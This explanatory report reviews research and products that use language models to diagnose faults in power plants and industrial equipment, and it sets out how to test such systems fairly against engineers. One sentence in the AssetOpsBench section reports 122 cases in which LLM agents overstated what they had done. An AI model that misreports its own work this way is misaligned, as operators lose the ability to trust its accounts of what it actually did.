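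A large language model (LLM) can diagnose an alarm from text. Software first summarizes the readings in words, such as "the ratio of feedwater to steam has risen 4% in six hours at steady load." It then retrieves relevant passages from manuals and past work orders, and the LLM lists likely causes with reasons and a suggested check. If a work order shows that a technician recalibrated the steam meter that morning, the LLM can move a faulty meter to the top of the list. The classifier and the causal model would miss the recalibration unless an engineer had included maintenance records in their inputs.

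*From Structured Graphs to Unstructured Evidence* (2026) suggests that LLMs can make good use of such records. It reports tests of four LLMs on nine synthetic faults in telecom and data-centre equipment, where the decisive evidence was often in free text. The strongest model named the cause and its type in every run, but all four did worse when they had to combine evidence about several pieces of equipment.

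LLMs have more trouble with sensor readings. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (McCabe, Lukens and Huang, 2026) tested LLM agents, language models that can choose and use software tools, on a simulated appliance. The agents struggled to identify faults consistently from sensor readings alone, and the best ones succeeded by narrowing the options step by step. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (Lee, Vidyaratne and colleagues, 2025), a Hitachi study, found that LLMs diagnosed best from summary statistics but often failed to adjust their predictions when faults recurred.

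### An LLM above a diagnostic tool

Because LLMs read documents well but sensor data less well, many designs have an LLM make the final diagnosis using a conventional diagnostic tool's answer and other evidence. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) tested whether this combination beats the tool alone on five datasets, none of them from a power plant. Three contain vibration recordings from bearings, one comes from a machine that etches computer chips, and one comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that is a standard benchmark.

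The main test used 150 runs of the simulated plant, 25 of normal operation and 25 of each of five faults, such as a lost feed stream or a sticking cooling-water valve. Each LLM received a summary of how far 52 variables had moved from normal, a description of the plant and a definition of each fault, and had to choose one of the six conditions. Kim put each case to each LLM three times. The first prompt gave only this evidence, and the second repeated it to measure how often answers change when the prompt doesn't. The third added the diagnosis of the tool, a logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) trained on 300 other runs.

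The tool alone was right in 83.3% of runs. The seven LLMs averaged 64.7% by themselves and 77.4% when shown the tool's diagnosis, which was still 5.9 points below the tool alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0 points).

| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the tool's answer | Own errors corrected when the tool was right | Own correct answers kept when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
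| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |

Kim calls the missed opportunity "unrealized complementarity". Two sources are complementary when each is right in some cases that the other gets wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either source had it would have scored 92.8%, 9.4 points more than the tool. The LLMs did not achieve this gain, mostly because they stuck to their own mistakes. They rejected 140 of the tool's 295 correct diagnoses that could have corrected their mistakes, but gave up only 15 of their 99 correct answers when the tool was wrong.

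Claude Opus 5.5 erred by ignoring every correction, and Claude Sonnet 5 erred by accepting nearly everything, beating the tool by only one run. Telling the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either lowered the average to 76.1%, and also reminding them of their first answer lowered it to 72.2%. With more reasoning effort, four of the models improved by 5.2 points on their own but by only 2.2 points in combination.

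Kim's prompt described the tool's answer as "not itself physical evidence", which may have led the LLMs to discount it and made the combination perform worse. Kim also chose a tool that disagreed with the LLMs often enough to study, so the possible gain may be smaller with other tools.

The mix of normal and faulty runs matters even more. The tool wrongly reported a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs (56%), while the combination did so in 9.7% of its answers on those runs. On runs with a real fault, Kim's counts imply that the tool was right 91% of the time and the combination 75%. A power plant runs normally most of the time, so the combination could score higher overall in a plant and still be worse at naming real faults.

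Neither the combination nor its better component had a clear advantage on the bearing data. Of 22 comparisons, one clearly favoured the combination, three clearly favoured the component, and 18 were inconclusive.

Kim also used one of the bearing datasets to test how easily bad advice misleads LLMs, by telling them that an engineer suspected the wrong fault. When given a general summary of the vibration, the LLMs changed about 34% of their correct answers, after allowing for answers that change anyway. When given evidence tied to the physics of bearings, they changed about 10%. For instance, a defect on a bearing's outer ring causes impacts at a frequency that engineers can calculate, so a peak at that frequency is strong evidence of the defect. But this kind of evidence can also make LLMs report faults in healthy bearings. In another bearing dataset, it raised the share of healthy recordings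 that they called faulty from 26% to 88%.

### Retrieval, fine-tuning and altered questions

Diagnosis also requires knowing which readings reveal which failures. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (Damarla and Zhu, 2026) tests this knowledge with 2,667 multiple-choice questions from IBM Research about ten kinds of machine, including steam turbines and industrial gas turbines. One question is which of five measurements is most relevant to a rotor winding fault in an electric motor, and the correct answer is electric current.

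Their first approach used no LLM. Software compared each answer option with similar options in 2,133 training questions and chose the one with the highest score:

score = average similarity to correct options − 0.75 × average similarity to incorrect options

Each average covered the two closest matches. The second approach used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight LLM from 2024, both as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on the same questions. Damarla and Zhu then tested everything on 534 new questions and on two altered versions of them.

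| Method | Original questions | Simpler alterations | More complex alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search (BM25) | 59.2% | 27.3% | 34.5% |
| Search by keywords and meaning | 73.4% | 29.2% | 27.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as released | 55.4% | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with examples in the prompt | 54.5% | 19.5% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning | 88.0% | 43.1% | 40.8% |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 33 points, but altering the questions more than halved it. The alterations included paraphrasing the questions, shuffling and relabelling the answer options, and adding misleading options. Damarla and Zhu did not score these changes separately, so their results do not show how much paraphrasing alone affected the score. Some altered questions also had several correct answers, which may explain why the unmodified LLM scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

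Even so, a search that needs no understanding of machines scored 73% on the original questions, which suggests that many of them closely resembled the training questions. Operators in a control room may ask questions that are less similar to the training questions. Larger and newer LLMs may perform better when the wording is altered, but a high score on familiar questions does not show that they do.

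### Limiting what the LLM decides

Some designers use fixed rules or models to limit an LLM's influence on the diagnosis. In *A Trustworthy Industrial Fault Diagnosis Architecture* (Wu, 2025), a naive Bayes model first diagnoses a rotating machine from its vibration. Qwen2.5-VL-32B-Instruct, an LLM that also accepts images, then examines the measurements and charts and gives its own diagnosis.

If the LLM and the Bayes model give the same diagnosis and at least one is confident enough, the system reports it. If their diagnoses differ, the system reports the LLM's only if the LLM's confidence passes a threshold and exceeds the Bayes model's by a set margin. In all other cases the system gives no diagnosis and calls for human review or more data. Because an LLM's stated confidence can be unreliable, Wu measures confidence by running the LLM several times and counting how often it gives the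 same answer.

Wu had 2,100 samples covering six faults and healthy operation, and kept a tenth for testing. The Bayes model was right 67.1% of the time, a small neural network 79.3% and the combined system 95.7%. In one case the Bayes model diagnosed a gear fault with 47% confidence, but the LLM correctly diagnosed looseness, because the vibration at twice the shaft's turning frequency was 72% as strong as the vibration at the turning frequency.

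A further step, calibration, adjusted the system's confidence to match how often it was right. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 19 percentage points to 4.

These results are less conclusive than they look. Wu did not report the LLM's accuracy without the Bayes model, so it is unclear whether the Bayes model helped. Wu also describes the data as simulated in one place and as coming from a real industrial environment in another. The rule is also weak because the Bayes model can block the LLM's answer but can never replace it with its own. In Kim's main test, when the two sources disagreed and one was right, the conventional tool was the right one about three-quarters of the time.

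*Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (Marandi, Hu and Modarres, 2026) restricts the LLM further. GPT-4o reads a plant's documents in advance and builds a functional knowledge graph, a map of what each part does and what depends on it. The paper's example is an emergency cooling system at Millstone Unit 1, a closed nuclear reactor. The graph links the goal of cooling the reactor to functions, then to components and the conditions each must meet. An AND gate means all the linked parts must work, and an OR gate means one is enough.

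Fixed software diagnoses the fault by following these links. The LLM only interprets the user's question, chooses which software tool to run and words the answer. When the user asks about failed valves at both ends of a heat exchanger, the software traces the effect upward to the loss of proper flow through the exchangers and then to emergency cooling. Engineers can check the gates one by one, as they can Huntly's voting rule.

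The gates linking functions to components need checking, because GPT-4o got between 4% and 11% of them wrong over five runs. It found every goal and function but missed one to three components each time. If it put an AND gate where an OR gate belonged, the software would report that cooling had failed when a backup was still working. Marandi and colleagues estimate that their method cuts the time needed to build such a model from months to days. They compared the graph with a reference version but did not test diagnoses of real faults.

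### An unstable flame in a coal-fired boiler

In *A multimodal feature fusion and large language model approach*, Pu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied an LLM to a real 660 MW coal-fired boiler. Coal plants increasingly have to run at low load to make room for renewable power, which makes their flames less stable. The researchers filmed the flame and matched each five-second clip with four operating readings: load, coal feed rate, the speed of the primary air that carries the coal, and the volume of secondary air that helps it burn. Senior engineers described each flame and recommended adjustments. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.2-3B, a small LLM, on these descriptions and on features that other neural networks extracted from the clips and readings.

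The system was right 89.5% of the time with both images and readings, 78.9% with images alone and 70.3% with readings alone. The readings contain little information about the flame's shape, and a better LLM could not recover information that the sensors did not record.

Pu and colleagues also calculated a stability index. It compares the current features, A, with features from stable running at the same load, B:

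index = (A · B) / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖)

An index of 1 means the two sets have the same pattern. The index averaged about 0.8 at 560 MW and 0.7 at 280 MW. The researchers proposed 0.6 as the threshold for judging stability.

In one fault at 560 MW, the flame was striking the furnace wall. Secondary air had fallen to about 85 cubic metres a minute and primary air had slowed to 24.8 metres a second, while coal feed had risen to 41.7 tonnes an hour. The boiler had too little air for its coal, and the air's swirl was too weak to hold the flame in place. The recommended response was to increase both air supplies and reduce the coal feed. In another fault, at 280 MW, secondary air was also too low, so an operator could not have distinguished the two faults from that reading alone. This time primary air was too fast, and the recommended response was to reduce it.

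The data came from one boiler over a few days. The engineers' judgments served as the correct answers, so the 89.5% measures how often the system agreed with them. The study did not test whether the recommended adjustments steadied the flame.

### Emerson's alarm and root-cause agents

Commercial products now offer similar diagnoses in the control room. Emerson (2026), which makes the Ovation control system for power and water plants, announced five AI agents on 27 July 2026 and planned to launch them that fall. According to the company, two of the agents deal with alarms and their causes.

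According to Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Alarm Insight Agent*, the agent adds an explanation and a first check to each alarm, and briefly summarizes the likely cause of an alarm flood. It also identifies repetitive and duplicate alarms, and prepares proposals for engineers to review.

Emerson's *Meet the Ovation Root Cause Agent* describes software that starts from an alarm, a sensor-drift alert or a user's question. It groups events by time, equipment, operating mode and shared sensors. It then consults tables that link faults to symptoms, as well as the plant's failure modes and effects analysis, which lists how each part can fail and what would follow. The agent checks whether the equipment is deteriorating, a sensor is faulty, the process has been disturbed or the operating mode has changed. It produces a ranked list of possible causes, with evidence and next checks. The software runs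 proprietary LLMs on computers at the plant, and people must approve any action.

Emerson reports that another of the five agents took seconds to find a failed condition that had been blocking an automatic sequence, and that this diagnosis would previously have taken hours. Emerson publishes no accuracy figures for the alarm or root-cause agents and does not name their LLMs. A buyer could repeat Kim's comparison by testing the plant's existing diagnostic tools on the same set of faults with and without the agent.

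### Typical errors

A common error is accepting a plausible but wrong cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), which covers software in autonomous heavy vehicles, notes that LLM agents tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. In its design, several LLM analysts work separately using different methods, and each must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. For the feedwater alarm, a leak and an open drain both explain the extra water, but only a leak puts steam into the furnace, so checking the fans will help tell them apart and rechecking the water flow will not.

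Software can also mistake a symptom for the cause. *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA* (2026) examines how an agent using Qwen3.7-Plus diagnoses the root causes of faults in software services. With its most accurate set of tools, the agent chose the wrong root cause in 16.4% of cases, although it had usually considered the right one. Even when it located the fault, it identified the type correctly only about half the time, often naming the fault after its most prominent symptom. A similar mistake in a boiler would be to blame the burners for overheated tubes when an upstream leak had deprived the tubes of cooling water.

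A failed sensor can look like failed equipment. If the steam meter reads low but make-up water and turbine output have not changed, the meter is more likely to have failed than the equipment. An LLM that receives only the faulty reading cannot tell which has failed. It needs a second measurement that depends on the same physical quantity.

The hardest error to prevent is assigning a fault to a known class when it belongs to none of them. Kim's LLMs had to choose one of six conditions, and a classifier divides its percentages among the causes in its training data. A "none of these" option helps, as does a rule like Wu's that refers uncertain cases to a person. Neither is reliable when a new fault closely resembles a familiar one, because the system may give a wrong diagnosis with high confidence. At Huntly, engineers looked first for rubbing and wear, and only later found missing blades. A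 classifier trained only on those two causes would have had to pick one of them.

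## What comparisons with experienced engineers show

A plant owner choosing a diagnostic system wants to know whether it finds the causes of faults as well as the engineers who do that work now. Suppliers and researchers often answer that engineers have validated the system, but "validated" can refer to four kinds of evidence, which prove different things.

| Kind of evidence | What happens | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
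|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with labels | Engineers label past cases, and researchers count how often the software gives the same answer | The software reproduces those engineers' judgments | Whether the judgments were right |
| Ratings of answers | Engineers read the software's diagnoses and score them | Engineers find the diagnoses clear, plausible or useful | Whether the diagnoses are correct |
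| Contest on unseen cases | Engineers and software diagnose the same new cases | Which of them is right more often on those cases | Whether the result holds for other faults and in a working control room |
| Outcomes in service | The owner compares outages, damage and costs with and without the software | The plant ran better or worse | Whether the software was the reason |

The study of flames in a 660 MW boiler, for example, measured only agreement with labels.

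### The 96.8% figure from Gimpo

Korea Western Power reports that AI diagnoses equipment abnormalities with 96.8% accuracy at its gas-fired plant in Gimpo, near Seoul, according to the newspaper Segye Ilbo (2026). The plant supplies heat and electricity. Lee (2024), who visited it for the newspaper Kukmin Ilbo, gives its capacity as 391 MW, with 263 MW from the gas turbine and 128 MW from the steam turbine. Doosan Enerbility built the gas turbine, the first Korean-made one for power generation, which entered commercial operation in July 2023.

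Korea Western Power developed the AI with KEPCO's research institute, the chip designer Rebellions, the AI developer Motif Technologies and the technology company Formit. Segye Ilbo reports that the partners collected about 1.4 million records on plant operation and safety. They then used eight Korean-made AI chips, an LLM and AI agents to demonstrate what they call autonomous plant operation. The AI now searches instrument readings for signs of trouble, which operators at Gimpo used to do themselves. A four-legged robot also checks equipment for heat, unusual noise and gas leaks. Kim Ha-young (2026) reported for the news agency Newspim that the project won the top prize for demonstrations and proofs of concept in a 2026 government contest.

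Korea Western Power does not appear to have published the test that produced the 96.8% figure. The missing details include the number of cases, the share that were faults, how the right answers were established, and how experienced engineers did on the same cases. The task is also unclear, since "diagnosing abnormalities" could mean naming the cause or only noticing that something is wrong. In March 2026 Korea Western Power and Doosan agreed to develop fault prediction and cause diagnosis for Gimpo, according to Segye Ilbo, so at least part of that work was not yet done.

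The share of faults matters most. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a test has 1,000 records and 32 of them (3.2%) are faults. Software that always answers "normal" will be right on the other 968 and score 96.8% without finding a single fault. Much better systems can get exactly the same score:

| System | Faults found | False alarms | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "normal" | 0 of 32 | 0 | 96.8% | 50.0% |
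| Finds half the faults | 16 of 32 | 16 | 96.8% | 74.2% |
| Finds every fault | 32 of 32 | 32 | 96.8% | 98.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of faults that a system finds and the percentage of normal records that it does not flag. It distinguishes the three systems, which ordinary accuracy cannot do. Gimpo's 96.8% accuracy would be a strong result if half of its test records were faults.

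The date of the records matters too. Lee reported in 2024 that the plant planned to replace its gas turbine with an upgraded model in March 2025. If the replacement went ahead, records from before and after it come from different machines, and a score on the old turbine is a poor guide to performance on the new one.

Korea Western Power also expects the AI and robots to be worth about 2.12 billion won a year. About half of that would come from a 1% improvement in heat supply efficiency, and 560 million won, roughly a quarter, from preventing equipment failures. These figures are forecasts, not results from operation. The company has said it will keep verifying the accuracy of the AI's analysis and the economic benefits.

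### When engineers rate the answers

Another Korean generating company, Korea Midland Power, has compared its AI assistant, KOMI-bot, more directly with experienced staff. In an internal evaluation, KOMI-bot was judged a match for highly skilled employees with ten or more years of service, according to Han, a reporter for the newspaper Seoul Shinmun. Han describes no test, so it isn't clear who made the judgment or what they compared.

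KOMI-bot's duties at the time make the judgment easier to believe but less relevant to diagnosis. It answered questions about procedures, regulations and laws, searched maintenance records for similar faults and suggested remedies, and drafted reports. It did not yet analyse live operating data, though this was planned. Software can search decades of maintenance records faster than any employee, but an experienced engineer is most valuable when a fault is unlike any in the records.

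Formal ratings are more informative when the raters do not know which system wrote each answer. In *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026), three specialists in vibration and machinery maintenance compared 100 pairs of fault reports on rotating machines without knowing their origin. In each pair, one report came from an LLM with further training on the task and the other from an LLM without it. On a five-point scale for technical accuracy, the model with further training averaged 4.50 and the other averaged 3.54.

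The raters also found the trained model's recommendations more useful, scoring them 4.48 against 3.83 for the untrained model's. One reason was that the untrained model kept recommending further checks when the evidence was already strong. The raters were right to mark this down if the diagnosis was correct, but an extra check might have revealed a wrong one. Because the comparison was between two versions of the software, it doesn't show how either would perform against an engineer.

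*Construction and Application of Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports both accuracy and ratings for power transformers. A transformer changes the voltage of electricity and has no combustion or high-speed shaft, so its faults are quite unlike those of a turbine or boiler. The system uses three LLM agents. One compares readings with thresholds, another weighs the probabilities of typical faults, and the third looks for similar cases in a database.

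The system correctly diagnosed 86 of 100 transformer fault cases, but with so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 78% to 91%. Because all 100 cases were faults, the test did not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on a healthy transformer. Adding a knowledge graph of past faults raised experts' average rating of the answers by 50% on qualities such as completeness and professional depth, but a thorough, professional explanation can still support the wrong diagnosis.

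### Benchmarks for the power industry

EPRI has built a benchmark that tests LLMs on questions about the electric power sector. Specialists in 35 subject areas wrote and reviewed the questions. EPRI Journal (2026) describes three phases. The LLMs first answer multiple-choice questions without web search, then answer them again with it. In the third phase, they answer some of the questions without answer choices, both with and without search. EPRI runs each model several times and reports how much the scores vary.

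The LLMs were much less reliable when they had to write their own answers than when they chose from four options, and control room operators facing a real alarm don't have a list of possible causes to choose from. EPRI found that web search helped on average, but warns that the average can hide cases where irrelevant or misleading sources led a model to a wrong answer. It recommends that engineers review any answer that affects safety or reliability. The benchmark compares LLMs with an answer key, and EPRI does not report how engineers would score on it.

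*AssetOpsBench* tests whether LLM agents can carry out maintenance work rather than answer questions about it. Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025) spent 18 months writing its 141 tasks with reliability engineers. The equipment consists of four chillers and two air-handling units that cool data centres. The agents can consult 2.3 million sensor readings, 4,200 work orders from 11 years, and 53 records of how parts fail.

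One task is to forecast a chiller's energy use for the coming week. The recent power readings are all zero because the chiller was not running, so the agent should explain that it has too little data for a forecast. An agent that extrapolates from the zeros may produce a neat but useless forecast. Power plants have many similar cases, since readings from a standby pump or a unit on outage can look like faults or like perfect health.

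The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 65% of the tasks when it could choose each step after seeing the result of the last, and 38% when it had to plan all the steps in advance. The researchers also searched the agents' records for new kinds of failure and found 122 cases in which an agent overstated what it had done. According to *Knowledge Graphs as the Missing Data Layer for LLM-Based Industrial Asset Operations* (2026), the benchmark has grown to 467 tasks and the top score is still about 65%. But GPT-4.1, which dates from April 2025, still leads the leaderboard, so the score is weak evidence of how well the agents that a plant could buy in late 2026 would perform.

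Most of the scoring in *AssetOpsBench* was automatic. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the seven LLMs tested, also judged whether each task was complete. Four experts scored 40 tasks themselves to check the automatic judging, and the researchers chose Llama 4 Maverick because it agreed with the experts better than the alternatives did. No engineer attempted the tasks, so it is unknown whether 65% is above or below what an experienced engineer would achieve with the same tools.

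### Practitioners and LLMs on the same questions

In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave people and LLMs the same test. They used software to turn 118 fault-detection rules written by specialists, mostly for equipment in buildings such as air handlers and chillers, into thousands of multiple-choice questions. Each question lists the conditions that triggered a rule, and the test-taker chooses the cause or action that fits them best.

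Nine engineering practitioners and 29 LLMs answered the same 40 questions, each with four options. The practitioners could not consult manuals or other resources.

| Score on the 40 questions | Practitioners | LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Average | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| Highest | 67.5% | 80.0% |

Seven LLMs scored higher than the best practitioner. The test had only 40 questions, so any of these leads could be due to chance, but six LLMs were clearly better than the average practitioner. Stronger LLMs have appeared since, so the lead over these practitioners has probably grown.

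The result is much weaker evidence of how LLMs compare with experienced specialists. None of the nine practitioners held a certificate in diagnosing faults of this kind, and three said they had only basic familiarity with the field. One of those three got the highest score. The people who wrote the rules had 10 to 15 years of experience, but they supplied the answer key and did not take the test. De Silva and colleagues also distinguish the practitioners from certified specialists, and do not claim that LLMs match certified specialists.

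All nine practitioners got the same 12 questions wrong, although the rule writers had graded them all as entry-level. If everyone had been guessing among four options, only about three of the 40 questions would have been missed by all nine. So many shared errors suggest that the practitioners had a different idea of the right answer from the rule writers. The practitioners may have been mistaken, but some of the official answers are also very vague, such as "Larger AHU problem" (AHU stands for air-handling unit). Only opening the equipment could show who was right, but the questions were written and involved no real equipment.

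The leading LLM answered 10 of those 12 correctly. Further tests suggest that recognising familiar rules contributed to scores like this. The researchers reversed the comparisons in the rules, for example by changing "above 80 °F" to "below 80 °F", so that the right choice became "none of the above". Claude Opus 4.6, which had the best score on the full benchmark, still chose the original answer 63% of the time. Feedwater flow above steam flow suggests a tube leak, so a plant engineer who read "feedwater flow below steam flow" would not look for one.

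*FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group, covers turbines and contains the 2,667 questions about sensors and failures that Damarla and Zhu later used for fine-tuning. Three human experts averaged 60.2% on a selection of the questions, and the best scored 66.2%. OpenAI's o1, then the strongest LLM on the benchmark, scored 60.4% on the full set, so the human and model scores are not directly comparable. The answer key also comes mainly from tables in international standards, so experts lose marks if they answer from experience that contradicts a table.

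### When experts disagree

If experienced engineers disagree about a case, agreement with any one of them is a poor measure of accuracy. A common way to measure disagreement is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When nearly every case is normal, two engineers can agree on most cases by chance. If each calls 90% of cases normal and they decide independently, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If the engineers actually agree on 90% of cases, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

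In the *DiagnosticIQ* test, pairs of practitioners chose the same answer 55% of the time on average, and a version of kappa for groups was 0.40. The four experts who checked the automatic judge in *AssetOpsBench* agreed more closely, with a kappa of 0.79 on whether the agent had retrieved the right data, which is largely a matter of fact, and 0.62 on whether a task was complete, which takes more judgment.

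Averaging several opinions makes the labels more stable. When a panel rated how realistic the *AssetOpsBench* tasks were, individual ratings were inconsistent (a reliability of 0.23 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but the panel's averages were very consistent (0.88). Consistent averages can still be wrong. A panel of engineers at Huntly, for example, might well have agreed on rubbing, which was not the cause.

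### A blind test at a nuclear plant

No published blind trial appears to compare a diagnostic system with experienced engineers on real gas turbine or boiler faults. The nearest equivalent at a power plant comes from nuclear inspection and concerns cracks in metal rather than alarms.

The lid of a pressurised-water reactor has 60 to 80 openings for tubes. Analysts use ultrasound to check the metal around these openings for cracks. EPRI Journal compares the data from one lid to four miles of recordings, of which perhaps a quarter of an inch deserves a closer look. EPRI developed an AI model to screen the data, and in field trials it flagged about 3% for analysts to examine.

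The model had to pass a formal qualification before the Ringhals plant in Sweden could use it. Inspectors first tried the method on metal samples that they could study beforehand. They then had to find flaws in similar samples without knowing where the flaws were. The model had to detect every flaw on its own before any analyst could see the data, and the analysts then completed the examination with its help. All the analysts passed. EPRI had also frozen the model so that the plant would use the same version that passed.

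This is much better evidence than a rating or an unexplained percentage, because the people who made the samples knew where the flaws were. But the article does not give the number of flaws or describe a group of analysts who took the same test without AI. The method also requires realistic samples. A workshop can make a cracked metal block, but deliberately breaking the blades of a working turbine to test a diagnosis is not practical.

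### How to run a fair trial

A trial for turbines or boilers would therefore need real past faults whose causes engineers confirmed by inspection, such as a leaking tube that they found and cut out. It would also need cases confirmed to be healthy. Plants mostly open machines that someone already suspects are faulty, so inspected cases will include few faults that everybody missed. Adding machines opened for scheduled overhauls would reduce this bias.

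The trial should use only faults that occurred after the period covered by the software's training records. If those records run to the end of 2024, for example, the faults should date from 2025 onwards. Each case should include only the sensor readings and documents that were available when someone had to make a decision. A work order that says "replaced leaking tube" reveals the diagnosis, even if a technician wrote it only a day after the alarm. An LLM's training data may also include public reports of well-known failures, so unpublished cases are better.

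Engineers and software should get the same information and time limit. This is difficult because engineers seldom diagnose from a fixed set of readings. They call a colleague, ask someone to check a drain valve or open another monitoring system, as the engineer at Huntly did. A trial that forbids this will underestimate them, because asking for the right check is a large part of the skill. One solution is to let both sides request further measurements and checks from a prepared file, and to record how many each side needs.

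Scorers should not know which answers came from software. LLMs have a recognisable style, so every answer should go onto the same short form, which records the cause, the confidence and the next action. The form should allow "none of these" and "not enough evidence" as answers, and the trial should include some cases where they are correct.

In a random sample of plant data, nearly every case would be normal, so a trial with 200 cases might contain no serious faults. The organisers can include many more faults than would normally occur in a plant, provided they report the results for each type of fault separately. They can then use the plant's real fault rate to work out how many warnings would be false. The engineers should not know how many cases are faults, because they would look harder for faults if they expected them in half the cases.

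A third group should consist of engineers who use the AI. Most plants will use the software this way at first, and the result can't be predicted from the separate scores of the engineers and the AI. The LLMs that consulted a diagnostic tool, for example, did worse than the tool itself. Engineers may likewise accept bad advice or reject good advice. Nobody can diagnose the same case afresh twice, so each engineer should see half the cases with the AI and half without it, and the halves should be swapped between engineers. The trial must keep the cases the software gets wrong, because the owner needs to know how often engineers catch its mistakes.

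### How many cases are enough

Comparing the two sides case by case tells more than comparing their totals. In both of the invented trials below, the software is right in 86 of 100 cases and the engineers in 80:

| Result | Trial A | Trial B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 74 | 80 |
| Only the software right | 12 | 6 |
| Only the engineers right | 6 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 14 |

Only the cases where one side was right and the other wrong show which is better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as the 12 to 6 in trial A would happen by chance about 24% of the time. The 6 to 0 in trial B would happen about 3% of the time, so it is much stronger evidence that the software is better. In trial A, the software and the engineers made different mistakes, so an owner who used both could catch faults that either would miss alone.

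These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Ten thousand readings from one leaking tube are really one case, because software that recognises the leak in one minute will probably recognise it in the next. Statisticians estimate the effective number of cases as

n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the total number of records, m is the number from each fault and ρ measures how alike the results within one fault are, from 0 to 1. Six leaks with 10,000 records each give N = 60,000. If ρ is 0.9, the effective number is only about seven.

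De Silva and colleagues found the same problem in their own benchmark. Its 5,180 questions about the most likely cause or action came from 118 rules, and gave about as much statistical information as 130 independent questions. Treating all the questions as independent gave a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points for a score of 75%. Correcting for the dependence between questions raised it to 7.5 points, which is larger than the gaps between the top LLMs.

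A perfect score also needs care. If a system misses a share p of faults, the chance that it misses none in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 3% after 100 faults without a miss and about 1% after 300. The coal-plant software that detected all 28 recorded mill events could still miss up to about 10% of such events. The rule is too rough for the neural networks that flagged all six boiler trips. The exact formula gives them an upper bound of 39%, even before allowing for the overlap between their training and test data.

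The rule applies separately to each type of fault, because a system that finds 300 dirty compressors may still miss cracked blades. If a turbine develops a particular fault once in 1,000 days, collecting 300 examples takes 300,000 machine-days, or about eight years of records from 100 turbines. Few owners have that many similar machines, so companies would have to pool failure records that they now keep confidential.

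## How a diagnosis becomes an automated action

In most plants, the operator still chooses and carries out the response after software diagnoses a fault. Automating this work requires more than a correct diagnosis, because the best response also depends on which equipment is available and how the rest of the plant will react.

In a hypothetical example, a boiler has two feedwater pumps running, each supplying half its water, and a third on standby. A bearing on one of the running pumps has reached 90 °C and is getting 1 °C hotter every minute. The protection system will trip that pump at 105 °C. The possible responses are to keep watching, to start the standby pump and take the hot one out of service, to run the unit back to a load that one pump can sustain, or to trip the hot pump immediately.

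### From diagnosis to equipment

The software starts with a list of actions that engineers have approved for this kind of fault and removes any that are currently impossible. For example, if technicians have taken the standby pump apart, the software removes the option to start it.

The software then predicts what each remaining action would do, ideally with a simulation that includes the fault. Only watching leaves (105 − 90) / 1 = 15 minutes before the trip, or less if the bearing heats up faster as it deteriorates. Starting the standby pump adds water, so the hot pump must slow at the same rate to keep the boiler's water level steady. Tripping the hot pump with no replacement running halves the water supply at once, and the unit may trip if its load does not fall quickly enough.

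Fixed checks compare these predictions with the plant's limits and reject any action that would violate one, such as starting a pump with too little water at its inlet. The software then waits for the operator's approval or goes ahead, depending on how much authority it has. It sends the command through the DCS rather than directly to the motor, so the plant's existing interlocks still apply. The protection system can trip the pump at any point.

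Finally, the software confirms that the action worked. The DCS may accept a "start" command even if no water flows, so the software should check the standby pump's flow, the boiler level and the bearing temperature. If the standby pump turns but delivers no water, the software should stop it, keep the hot pump in service and alert the operator, who may have to run the unit back.

### Choosing when the diagnosis is uncertain

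Suppose there is a 70% chance that the bearing is failing and a 30% chance that its temperature sensor is wrong. The expected cost of each response is

expected cost = 0.7 × (cost if the bearing is failing) + 0.3 × (cost if the sensor is wrong)

| Response | Cost if the bearing is failing | Cost if the sensor is wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | $400,000 | $0 | $280,000 |
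| Start the standby pump | $20,000 | $5,000 | $15,500 |
| Run back | $60,000 | $50,000 | $57,000 |
| Trip the pump | $100,000 | $90,000 | $97,000 |

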